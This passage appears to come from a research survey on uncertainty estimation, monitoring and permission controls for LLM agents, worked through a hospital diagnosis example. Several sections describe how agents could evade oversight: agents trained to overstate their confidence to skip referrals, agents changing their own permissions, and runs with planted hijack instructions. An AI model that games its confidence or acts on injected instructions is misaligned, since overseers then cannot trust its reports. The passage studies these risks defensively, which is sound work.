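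The agent's influence on its own inputs doesn't invalidate the guarantee here, because Ren and colleagues collected past runs in which the robot had taken the correct action at every earlier step. In a new run, as long as the sets contain the right action, the robot either takes it or gets it from a person, so it stays on the same path as those past runs. If a set omits the right action, the run already counts as a failure. In 50 trials of sorting toy food with a robot arm, with a target success rate of 75%, the robot planned correctly in 76% and completed the task in 74%. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

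Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, applied the idea to agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. They tested six combinations of navigation model and benchmark. Treating each step as a separate case gave coverage below the target in five of them, although part of that shortfall may have come from testing in new buildings. Their own method also uses the worst step of each route, but adjusts the score for the model's confidence:

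$$\tilde s = \max_t \frac{1 - p(a_t^*)}{2 - p_{\max,t}}$$

where $p(a_t^*)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $t$ and $p_{\max,t}$ is that of the model's favourite move. If the correct move had a probability of 0.2, the step scores 0.67 when the favourite had 0.8 and only 0.50 when the favourite had 0.4. Confident mistakes therefore count for more, and the sets grow where the model is unsure.

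When past and new routes came from the same pool, the share of routes whose sets contained the correct move at every step was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. Covering whole routes required large sets. In new buildings, with a 90% target, one navigation model's sets averaged 6.7 moves, up from 2.6 when each step was treated as a separate case. The average share of steps covered rose from 85.4% to 96.5%.

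Feliren and colleagues also simulated asking for help. The same model reached its destination 71.2% of the time alone. When it asked for help whenever its set contained more than 8 moves, it succeeded 91.1% of the time and asked at 32.3% of steps. The simulated helper knew the whole building and never made mistakes. The guarantee relies on past routes that the agent took alone. Help changes where the agent goes next, so the guarantee doesn't extend to assisted routes.

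### Pipelines with several components

The same approach works for systems built as a fixed chain of components. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) sets a single threshold from the worst component score in each past case. The test system had three stages, which found names in news text, linked them to a database and sorted them into types. With a target of 90%, all three stages passed together in 96.4% of texts, compared with 93.4% using the Bonferroni correction and 86.5% using a separate threshold for each stage.

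These figures are weak evidence of correctness, because Kotte's scores use each stage's confidence in its own top answer instead of the probability of the correct answer. "Coverage" here means that confidence was high enough at all three stages. All the failures were in the hardest fifth of the texts, where the rate was 82%, so the average hid a weak group. With a target of 80%, the joint method reached only 76.6%, which suggests that the past and new texts weren't fully exchangeable even though both came from the same news collection. Kotte expects the method to carry over to agents but didn't test it on any.

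Joint calibration requires someone to run all the components on the same past cases and see their scores. A hospital that buys its components from different companies may get only a separate error rate for each. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studies what can still be guaranteed. For two components that miss in events $E_1$ and $E_2$,

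$$P(E_1 \cup E_2) = P(E_1) + P(E_2) - P(E_1 \cap E_2)$$

If two components each miss 5% of cases and both miss the same 2%, the total error is 8% instead of 10%. Li tested this on a system in which language models first classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. Adding the two error rates met the 90% coverage target, with average coverage of 92.7%. Checking both components together on a large sample tightened the limit by 13.7%, but with too small a sample the result was worse than addition. Without access to both components at once, the gain was only 0.6%. Addition therefore loses little in a chain of two, but the loss could be much greater over the dozens of steps in a typical agent's run.

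### When new cases differ from past ones

All these guarantees no longer hold if the new cases come from a different source. When Feliren and colleagues set their thresholds using familiar buildings and tested the agents in new ones, the share of fully covered routes fell below the target in five of the six combinations. Wang and colleagues' robot planner reached 98.1% against a 95% target in 80 missions with unfamiliar objects, but the theory did not guarantee that it would meet the target.

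Li found a far worse failure after moving traffic classifiers from one data set to another. In all 12 tests, the prediction sets missed the true label every time, even where the classifier's top answer was right up to 78% of the time. Nearly all the sets were empty. This can happen when a model is very confident on familiar data. If it usually gives the true label a probability of 0.99, the threshold may exclude every label below 0.98, including a correct one that gets 0.90 on new data.

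An empty set is at least a visible warning if the agent treats it as one. KnowNo would call a person, because it acts alone only when the set contains exactly one action. Feliren and colleagues fill an empty set with the model's top-ranked move, which makes it look like a set of one. An agent with that rule would act alone in almost every case, even though its guarantee had failed completely.

Statisticians have developed two main corrections. One, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to past cases of the kinds that are more common in the new setting. If patients over 80 are three times as common at the new hospital, each past patient over 80 counts three times as much. This method requires a good estimate of how patients at the two hospitals differ, and it assumes that the same findings still indicate the same diseases.

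Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the permitted error rate after each case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. With a 10% target and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the rate by 0.009 and makes the next sets larger, while a success raises the rate by 0.001. The changes balance when one set in ten misses. This brings the long-run error rate close to the target even as conditions change. But the agent has to learn the truth soon after each case, and a confirmed diagnosis may take months. None of the agent experiments above used either correction.

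### Monitoring an agent at every step

A supervisor may also want an alarm when a run is going wrong. Checking an agent repeatedly with an ordinary statistical test produces too many false alarms, because each check is another chance for one. If a test has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, 50 checks of a healthy run have a 92% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect in systems that use one language model to grade another. When nothing was wrong, a commonly used repeated test raised an alarm in 75% of data streams on one benchmark and 67% on another. A test designed for continuous monitoring raised one in about 3%.

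Tests of the second type are anytime-valid, which means that their false alarm rate holds however often someone looks. They are based on an e-process, a running total of evidence that behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler starts with 1 and bets that the run will fail. After each step, a separate program called a verifier scores the agent's progress, and the total becomes

$$M_t = \frac{p_0(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_1(s_1,\dots,s_t)}$$

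where $p_0$ is the probability of those scores in runs that fail and $p_1$ their probability in runs that succeed. In a successful run the bets are fair, so the total has at most a probability of $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the alarm should therefore sound at 20.

Suppose low scores occur independently at 60% of steps in failing runs and 30% in successful ones. Each low score then doubles the total, which starts at 1, and each high score multiplies it by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Five low scores in a row bring the total to 32 and set off the alarm. If one high score comes before the fifth low one, the total after all six is only about 18, and the agent continues.

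*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) used sequential tests of this kind to monitor two tool-using language-model agents and one step-by-step reasoning model on six sets of questions, including medical exams. The tests relied on estimates of $p_0$ and $p_1$ from past runs, which weren't accurate enough for the theoretical limit on false alarms to hold. A variant of the $1/\alpha$ rule exceeded its permitted false alarm rate on two of the three data sets in the main comparison.

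They therefore set the limit as KnowNo does, by recording the highest total in each successful past run and choosing a value that few of these totals exceeded. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), the guarantee now holds only with high probability over the choice of past runs, but the alarm catches more failures. The alarm kept to its permitted rate on all six data sets. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, with a permitted rate of 40%, it stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Acting on the verifier's raw scores caught 84% of failures but stopped 60% of successful runs.

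The guarantee limits how often the monitor interrupts a good run, which saves computation and staff time. It doesn't limit missed failures, which are more dangerous for a patient. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a designer can swap the roles of success and failure. The monitor would then treat every run as failing until it had enough evidence of success to let the agent act alone, and would clear at most 5% of failing runs. But that limit would have to be calculated from past failures. With the settings Sadhuka and colleagues used, a 5% limit requires at least 116 of them, all from cases like the ones the agent will meet.

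## The view that one confidence number is not enough

A hospital can see from a low confidence score that an agent may fail, but not what would help. An agent might report 60% confidence because an instruction is ambiguous, which the doctor could clear up if asked. It might also report 60% when it can't identify a bacterium, which the doctor may not be able to do either. Supporters of this view want agents to report these two kinds of doubt separately. Some also want a monitor to predict how much asking a question or handing over the decision would improve the outcome, instead of how likely the agent is to fail.

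### Where the two-way split breaks down

*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that reporting two numbers, for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, instead of one confidence number fails for agents in conversation. It also argues that researchers don't agree on what the two terms mean.

Their simplest example is a learner that has to estimate $\theta$, the probability that the answer to a question is yes. After training, it considers only two hypotheses possible, $\theta = 0$ (the answer is always no) and $\theta = 1$ (the answer is always yes). If both are equally plausible, the entropy formula from the first section gives a total uncertainty of one bit. Each hypothesis makes the answer certain, so the whole bit is epistemic, which is the maximum. But other researchers define epistemic uncertainty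 by how many hypotheses remain. The data have ruled out every value between 0 and 1, so on this definition the learner's epistemic uncertainty is close to zero.

The two definitions can also rank learners in opposite orders. Counting hypotheses gives the most epistemic uncertainty possible to a learner that has seen no data and finds every value of $\theta$ equally plausible. The entropy formula gives the same learner only 0.28 bits, because the total entropy is 1 bit and the average entropy under each hypothesis is 0.72 bits. A third group of researchers measures how far a case lies from the training data, and they couldn't determine the learner's epistemic uncertainty without knowing how many similar cases it had seen.

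Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose an illness is common in infants and the elderly but rare in between, and a hospital models the risk as a straight line in age. The line will fit badly however many patients the hospital adds to the data. Some researchers call the remaining error aleatoric because more data can't reduce it, while others call it epistemic because a curved model would reduce it.

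The evidence also gives little reason to report aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the two with a wide range of methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the estimates. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at spotting unfamiliar inputs, and the epistemic estimates were about as good as the aleatoric ones at predicting where human labellers disagreed.

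Better estimators than the ones those experiments tested might still separate the two types of uncertainty. Lin and colleagues cite Ahdritz and colleagues (2024), who trained small probes on a language model's internal activations. The probes could separate questions that have no definite answer from questions that a larger model could answer. So a model may contain information about the difference that its output probabilities don't show.

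In a conversation, the same uncertainty can switch between aleatoric and epistemic, and better estimators wouldn't prevent this. Suppose an agent is diagnosing a patient. At turn three, its uncertainty is aleatoric because it has a fixed record of what the patient has said, and no amount of training would make that record enough to determine the diagnosis. But if the agent can ask another question at turn four, the uncertainty is reducible and therefore epistemic. Once it stops asking, the uncertainty is aleatoric again. The engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen concluded in 2009 that the labels mainly reflect which uncertainties someone intends to reduce. Kirchhof and colleagues take up this conclusion and suggest starting from the task, such as deciding when to abstain, and using whatever estimates help with it.

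### Three proposals and their limits

Their first proposal is to measure underspecification, the uncertainty that arises because the user hasn't fully stated the task or its context. If $t$ runs over the tasks the user might have in mind,

$$P(y \mid x) = \int P(y \mid t)\,P(t \mid x)\,dt$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far and $y$ is what the model writes next. Suppose that the doctor is equally likely to want antibiotics now or after the culture results, and that the agent knows exactly what to do in either case. Its next action is then a coin toss, although it has no medical doubt at all.

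Missing context can also make an answer uncertain. The question "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries. Min and colleagues (2020) found ambiguities of this sort in 56% of the test questions in a set of real Google queries. More training can't supply what the user left out, so the model has to detect that context is missing. In tests from 2024, the best model, GPT-3.5, detected ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, but it is now several generations old.

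In the second proposal, interactive learning, the agent reduces this uncertainty by asking follow-up questions. The user may not know the answers, and will lose patience if there are too many questions. A model may also ask a question because similar conversations in its training data contained it, even though the answer is already in the patient's record.

Finally, Kirchhof and colleagues want agents to express the remaining doubt in words. Instead of "60%", the agent would name endocarditis and lymphoma, explain why it can't choose between them and add that a blood culture would help. This resembles a prediction set with reasons attached, but without the guarantee. The text would have to reflect the model's uncertainty rather than list diagnoses that often appear together in its training data. It is also unclear whether people would read such hedges as intended.

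They also give arguments against their own position. The old terms still convey the rough purpose of a method, and they remain useful in training, when developers choose which new examples to label. A model may learn good follow-up questions by imitation, without any theory of uncertainty, in areas such as customer service where there are plenty of recorded conversations. Numbers also work better than sentences when the recipient is another program, which can compare them with a threshold. This last point applies to much of what happens inside an agent, where most messages go to tools and other components.

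### Choosing a question by expected information gain

An agent that is going to ask questions needs a way to choose them. Kirchhof and colleagues suggest estimating how much each question would reduce uncertainty, an idea that the statistician Dennis Lindley applied to scientific experiments in 1956. Let $Y$ be the unknown fact, such as the cause of a fever, and $A$ the answer to question $q$. The expected information gain is

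$$\text{IG}(q) = H(Y) - \mathbb{E}_a\big[H(Y \mid A=a)\big] = H(A) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(A \mid Y=y)\big]$$

The middle expression is the present uncertainty about the cause minus the average uncertainty about it after hearing the answer. The expression on the right has the same value and is often easier to compute. It is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the cause.

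Suppose the agent gives endocarditis a probability of 50%, and lymphoma and a drug reaction 25% each, which is 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis. It also gives a 50% probability that the doctor wants it to wait for the cultures. For simplicity, assume that a blood culture is positive only in endocarditis, that the fever followed a new medicine only in a drug reaction, and that half the patients with each illness have night sweats.

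| Question or test | Gain about the diagnosis (bits) | Gain about the request (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Take a blood culture | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ask the patient if the fever followed a new medicine | 0.81 | 0 |
| Ask the patient about night sweats | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the doctor whether to wait for the cultures | 0 | 1.00 |

The agent can't predict the answer about night sweats any better than a coin toss, but the answer wouldn't help it choose between diagnoses because it is equally likely under all of them. An agent that always asked the question whose answer was hardest to predict would waste a turn on this one. The two columns also show why the source of doubt matters, because no answer from the doctor about her instructions reduces the uncertainty about the disease.

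Information gain ignores the burden of asking a question. Unlike value of information, it also ignores whether the answer would change the treatment. It depends on the agent's forecasts of the answers, and language models gave incoherent forecasts of this kind in the diagnostic tests of Yamin, Tang and colleagues.

### Separate scores for the request and the action

A cruder approach is to ask the model for two numbers. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, prompted agents to write a request uncertainty before each action and an action confidence after it. A request uncertainty of 0 means the goal has exactly one reading, 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 means critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent must ask for clarification.

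To test this, Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two existing benchmarks. The missing detail was a colour or material in the online shop WebShop, and an object or destination in the household simulator ALFWorld, which left requests like "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the original request and carried on. Five language models each attempted 100 tasks per setting. The two comparison methods each used a single confidence score, and one kept past scores in the agent's log, as AUQ does.

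The table shows how well the agents chose when to ask, measured by F1 and averaged over the five models. F1 combines the share of an agent's questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests it asked about, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Household tasks | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| One confidence score, kept in the log | 0.50 | 0.21 |
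| Separate scores for request and action | 0.68 | 0.46 |

Separate scores raised F1 by 73% over the plain single score on the household tasks. But an agent that always asked for clarification would get an F1 of about 0.67 when half the requests are incomplete, so F1 alone doesn't show whether the scores distinguish complete from incomplete requests. On the household tasks they did, with an average accuracy of 68%, compared with 50% for always asking. On the shopping tasks their average accuracy was 49%, no better than guessing.

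Better questions didn't reliably lead to better results either. Across all five benchmarks in the study, average task success was 28.6% with a single score and 27.0% with separate scores. That gap could be chance, but some individual drops were much larger. With GPT-5.1, success on simulated websites fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev found that the agents often spent much of their reasoning on whether the goal was clear and gave little thought to the action. Training models to judge when to ask for clarification may avoid this problem. He cites SAGE-Agent, where training raised a small model's accuracy in deciding when to ask from 36.5% to 65.2%. Real requests are vague in less regular ways than requests with a word deleted.

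### What an intervention would change

Knowing the source of doubt helps an agent choose what to ask, but it still has to decide whether asking is worthwhile at this point in the task. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that no estimate of the risk of failure can settle this, however well calibrated. The relevant quantity is the intervention advantage. For an intervention $i$ after history $h$, it is

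$$A_i(h) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{do}(i), h] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h]$$

where $U$ is the utility of the final outcome, including the cost of intervening.

Two runs of the diagnostic agent each have a 40% risk of failure. Success scores 1, failure scores 0, and asking a specialist subtracts 0.05. In the first run, the agent hasn't given any antibiotics, so the specialist can still order useful cultures. Asking raises the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.95, so the advantage of asking is 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.60 = 0.30. In the second run, the patient has already received the drug and the harm has already occurred. Asking raises the chance of success only to 0.62, so the advantage is −0.03.

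A risk threshold treats both runs alike. With a threshold below 40%, the agent asks in both and wastes 0.03, while with one above 40% it asks in neither and loses 0.30. Recalibration doesn't help, because cases with the same score still match after any rescaling. Learning to defer already accounts for the expert's errors in a single decision, and intervention advantage extends the comparison to everything that happens afterwards.

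Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters in ALFWorld. They replayed each run to a chosen point and tried three options from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting, which had a utility of zero. They then trained several versions of a controller on the results. The versions used the same information about the run and the same type of model, and differed only in the quantity they learned to predict. Regret is the average utility lost compared with the best of the three options.

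| What the controller predicts | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail if it continues | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| Advantage of handing over | 0.152 |
| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 |
| Utility of handing over | 0.094 |
| Utility of both options, as two scores | 0.069 |

Most of the improvement came from predicting the advantage of handing over instead of predicting failure, and a single number was enough for that. This counts against the claim that one number can't suffice, but not against the claim that a failure score can't. The second number helped because the controller could also quit. If handing over is worth −0.2 and continuing is worth −0.5, the advantage of handing over is 0.3, even though quitting is better than either. The second number mattered more when the expert was weak. With an expert who could take only two or three steps, only the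 two-number version still beat predicting failure.

The replay experiments mostly used an ideal expert. In a live test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took over when called. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded in 45%. A controller based on predicted failure handed over 48% and succeeded in 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help was to have the same model check its answer and try again.

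### When stepping in does harm

In the example of the two runs, asking caused a loss of at most 0.03, but interrupting an agent can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict failure from an agent's steps. It ranked failing runs above successful ones with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the log. On questions that require combining several facts, the success rate of agents based on MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to at most 38.5%, while that of GLM-4.7 agents fell by 0 to 4 points.

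The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without help, $r$ the share of those that intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successful runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

$$pr - (1-p)d$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a pilot on 50 household tasks, Vasudev and colleagues estimated that intervention rescued 12% of failing runs by Qwen-3-8B agents and ruined 56% of successful ones. It would therefore help only if more than 82% of runs failed anyway. About 89% did, and in the full test intervention raised success from 5.8% to as much as 8.6%.

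Most hospitals that can run a simulator could run a pilot like this, but its estimate is imprecise. Only about one pilot task in ten succeeded without help, so the 56% figure is based on a handful of cases. The result is also an average, so a hospital can use it to decide whether to switch the monitor on for a particular agent, but not which runs to interrupt.

### Estimating an outcome that nobody observes

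The main difficulty with intervention advantage is that it compares two futures, only one of which happens. If a specialist takes over and the patient recovers, the record doesn't show whether the agent would have managed alone. Failure scores don't have this problem, because every run that nobody interrupts eventually succeeds or fails.

In a simulator, researchers can run an agent from the same step with and without help. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Uncertainty to Action*, using 1,864 runs by two agents on three benchmarks. They returned to every step except the last and tried four kinds of help: a prompt to reflect, a critic's comments, a next action from a stronger model, and advice drawn from past failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings, or about 44 per run.

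They then compared these endings with 14 uncertainty scores, all based on token probabilities. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, the scores together predicted failure moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the best scores for predicting failure were not the best for finding the step where advice would help the most. The two rankings of the scores were nearly unrelated for one agent and partly reversed for the other. The most consistent guide to where to help was the probability that the model gives to "True" when shown its own output. This score was among the weakest predictors of failure for one agent and worse than chance for the other. Even so, its median rank correlation with the benefit of advice at each step was only 0.15.

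An agent's first identified mistake can come well after the best time to intervene. In runs that help could rescue, intervening was most useful around the middle, but the first step that a judge marked as wrong usually came in the last third. Similarly, a doctor reviewing a failed case might point to the wrong prescription, when the best time to help was before the agent narrowed its list of diagnoses.

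Li and colleagues used the alternative endings to train a monitor that estimates the benefit of help at each step and limits how many successful runs it disturbs. The monitor improved on leaving the agent alone in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and timing, by 7.8 points on average. It beat the best of five existing methods triggered by uncertainty in 11 of them, by 2.9 points on average. Training the same monitor to predict failure helped much less when it reviewed finished runs. Success for one agent on AppWorld rose from 69.0% to 69.3%, compared with 73.4% when the monitor learned from measured benefits.

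This approach takes a lot of computation, and each new agent, type of task or form of help needs new data. Fewer expert runs may be enough, since Zhang and colleagues kept 92% of their gain with only a quarter of them. Chance also affects how each run ends. When they repeated both options five times at 72 points in household tasks, the best choice changed at 4.2% of those points. A hospital can't restart a real patient's treatment from the same point, so it would have to replay simulated patients, and any errors in how the simulation models patients' responses would carry over into its estimates.

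*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to learn from real cases without replaying them. The agent first writes down the answer it would give alone. A score then estimates the probability that support, such as a clinician's advice or more test results, would materially improve the answer. If the score is above a threshold, the agent always asks for support. If it is below, the agent still asks in a small random share of cases, say 5%. At that rate, the system counts each random request that proves useful as representing 19 similar cases in which the agent didn't ask. It uses the resulting estimate of missed opportunities to adjust the threshold until the share of useful opportunities the agent misses is close to a chosen limit.

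The method does not require new cases to resemble old ones, and its randomness only adds help, so no patient loses a consultation for the sake of the experiment. In tests on medical information gathering, database queries, household planning and mathematics, it requested support far less often than a language model that made this decision without the method, with a similar or lower rate of missed opportunities.

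Someone still has to judge whether the support helped. Kiyani and colleagues normally count it as useful if the first answer was wrong and the second was right, which in medicine may take months to establish. When the support is reliable, they accept a change in the answer instead of proof that the second answer corrected the first. The comparison also requires the agent to hold back its first answer until it has the second. This is easy with a proposed diagnosis, but if the agent has already given antibiotics, the specialist can no longer examine the patient untreated.

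## The view that safety should rest on outside checks and limited permissions

All the methods so far depend on an estimate of how likely the agent is to be wrong, how well it did on similar past cases, or how much getting help would improve the outcome. Supporters of this view expect such estimates to fail sometimes and want patients to stay safe when they do. They would limit what the agent can do and check its work by means that don't depend on its own judgement.

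Developers of working agents already tend to take this approach. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 deployed or pilot systems. In 68% of cases, the agent ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Teams achieved reliability mainly through the design of the system around the model. The data are from April to November 2025, and developers may let today's more capable models run longer.

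### Errors that a confidence score can't reveal

Suppose the agent opens the record of another patient with the same surname. It reads the notes correctly, reasons well and reports 95% confidence in its diagnosis, which may be accurate for the patient in the record. Sampling ten answers doesn't help because all ten start from the wrong record. Lin and colleagues describe the same problem in agents that operate computers through screenshots. Once an agent has misread the screen, even a well-calibrated estimate of confidence in its later reasoning can be misleading, because the estimate assumes the screen was read correctly. A barcode scanner that compares each order with the patient's wristband would catch the mix-up regardless of the agent's confidence.

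Training can also corrupt the score. Lin and colleagues warn that training agents on their own uncertainty may give them an incentive to manipulate the signal without fixing the underlying errors. The incentive can be very small. If a diagnosis has a true chance $p$ of being right and the agent states $c$, its expected Brier score is

$$p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

The expected penalty is lowest when $c = p$, so a Brier penalty alone rewards honesty. But suppose that $p$ is 0.85 and the agent may act alone at 0.90. Stating 0.90 raises the expected penalty by only 0.0025. If training also gives a bonus of 0.01 for finishing without a referral, the agent scores better by overstating its confidence. More of its diagnoses then pass the threshold without being any more accurate.

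### Checks that don't use the agent's judgement

A hospital can check many of the facts and actions around a diagnosis, even though it can't test most diagnoses the way programmers test code. Ordinary software can compare a dose with the patient's weight, look up allergies in a second database, or block an order that relies on an old laboratory result. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) gives a constructed medical example in which an agent retrieves an outdated record, and a check on the record's age stops the run before the clinically dangerous step.

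Each check covers only what its designer thought to test. For example, an order can pass a dose check even if the drug is for an illness the patient doesn't have. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that later components may treat a score from one such check as evidence of how reliable the whole result is.

### Permissions based on what can be undone

A designer can also limit the damage from errors that no check catches. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes, from R0, which includes reading a file, to R4, which includes sending information to outsiders. An action belongs in R1 only if someone can restore the earlier state exactly. That person needs a full record of the state and the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. R2 allows a small, agreed difference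 to remain. The software puts any action it doesn't recognise into R4, and by default it asks a person before every action in R2 or above.

An edit to a draft note can meet all three conditions for R1, but a prescription can't once a pharmacy has received it, even if the agent can delete it from the patient's record. A doctor's approval doesn't change this. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats who must approve an action as separate from whether anyone can undo it. Undoing an action can also cause harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased whatever a colleague had added since the agent's edit.

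The right permissions also depend on where the agent is working. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage computer servers. The agents can change a development copy freely, but they need approval to change the live system and can't delete anything from it. Each approval covers one exact action and then expires. Under the same rule in a hospital, an agent couldn't use a doctor's approval of one dose to order another. The system hands the case to a person after repeated failed repairs, or after a change that doesn't improve the original problem. This rule relies on observed results, so it needs no confidence score.

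Permission systems also have to prevent agents from changing their own permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that lets agents edit a user's project files without asking. Agents must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because doing so could change their own permissions.

Waghmare and Sufi tested their rules on 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs with planted instructions meant to hijack the agent, the researchers could identify the harmful action that followed. Their software would have asked a person about all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that only separated reading from writing would have asked about 18. The software flagged the other 11 because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak once the agent had read private data. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked 1,904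 times, or about 1.6 times per run, which is only nine more requests in total than under the simpler rule. Replaying recorded runs can't show whether people would have refused the harmful actions.

### Failures outside the model

Suppose a laboratory reports a positive blood culture on Monday, but the data feed to the agent stopped on Sunday. The agent still sees "result pending" and recommends waiting. A more accurate model would give the same advice. Lin and colleagues report that *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-Based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) found this pattern in safety-critical deployments. In several reviews of failures, stale data, unclear handovers to people and coordination delays contributed more than model error. These reviews show that improving the model can leave much of the risk in place, although they covered selected failures and so can't show how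 common each cause is overall.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) analysed 385 faults in agent software from 40 widely used projects and found that failures rarely stayed within one component. It recommends checking at runtime that outside services still behave as expected, and deciding in advance what the agent should do when they don't.

Handovers need the same attention. *From Assistance to Agency* (2026), a paper on software operations, notes that unclear authority between an agent and the engineer on call can delay a response or lead them to take conflicting actions. In a hospital, the agent might flag a patient for "the medical team" while each doctor assumes that another has responded. A monitor that measures how long each request has waited would catch this problem, which even a perfectly calibrated confidence score would miss.

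### Why correlated votes count as one

Many designers use other AI agents as the outside check, because they are cheaper than doctors and can review every case. This works only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. Let $h$ be the hypothesis that the patient has an infection, and let $v_1,\dots,v_m$ be the answers of $m$ agents. The answers multiply the odds of $h$ by

$$\prod_{j=1}^{m} \frac{P(v_j \mid v_1,\dots,v_{j-1},\,h)}{P(v_j \mid v_1,\dots,v_{j-1},\,\text{not } h)}$$

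The five advisers in the first section are each right 70% of the time, so every factor is 7/3 if they err independently. But if the last four always give the same answer as the first, then once the first answer is known, theirs have a probability of 1 whether or not the patient has an infection. Each of those four factors is therefore 1/1, and the five votes count as one.

Extra checkers also help less when their errors are partly correlated with the agent's. Suppose an agent makes 10 errors in 100 cases and an independent checker catches 90% of them, so one error gets through. If four of the ten errors come from a falsehood that both models learned in training, the checker misses all four and about 4.6 errors get through. A second checker that learned the same falsehood lowers this to about 4.1, and adding more such checkers can't lower it below four.

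Radpour (2026) concludes in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that an imperfect AI system can be a valuable second check on people if it doesn't share their lapses of attention.

### Detecting false consensus

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that false consensus can also affect AI systems that evaluate other agents' work.

In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to detect agreement that comes from communication. They run the same group of agents on each question twice, once with messages between them and once without. For each run, they build a graph that links agents whose answers may depend on one another. The links represent who could see whose messages, which agents tended to fail together on similar past questions, and which share a model, a role or an answer. A neural network compares the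 two graphs and estimates the probability that the group's answer is right.

The method can also raise confidence. If three of eight independent agents say "endocarditis" and the other five each name a different illness, the probability that endocarditis is correct may be higher than its 38% share of the answers.

The method reached an average AUROC of 0.836 across five sets of questions and five patterns of communication, compared with 0.735 for the best earlier method and 0.728 for vote counting (the share of agents that agreed). It scored 0.822 on communication patterns left out of its training. The comparison with the silent run contributed little, raising the score from 0.813 to 0.819 when added to a version that used only the graph of the communicating agents. Most of the improvement over vote counting therefore came from modelling which agents were connected and tended to fail together.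 This modelling requires past questions with known answers.

Comparing the two runs can't reveal an error that every agent makes even without communicating with the others. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) proposes a test for unanimous answers to medical questions. The system searches for outside documents that contradict the consensus, shows them to all eight copies of the model and counts how many keep their answer. The test can only help if the search finds the right documents.

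### Agents in teams check less

A team may also fail because no agent takes responsibility for the whole result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below 1,000 dollars per patient. Treatment cost 4,000 dollars and discharge cost 500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be 1,445 dollars per patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss.

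Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but at most about 5 for the other two models.

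A language model then checked the transcripts for whether any agent had done each of three things: tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. The next table shows each arrangement's gain over the basic team in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points averaged over the models, and how much of that gain remained after accounting for these behaviours.

| Arrangement | Gain over basic team | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
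|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
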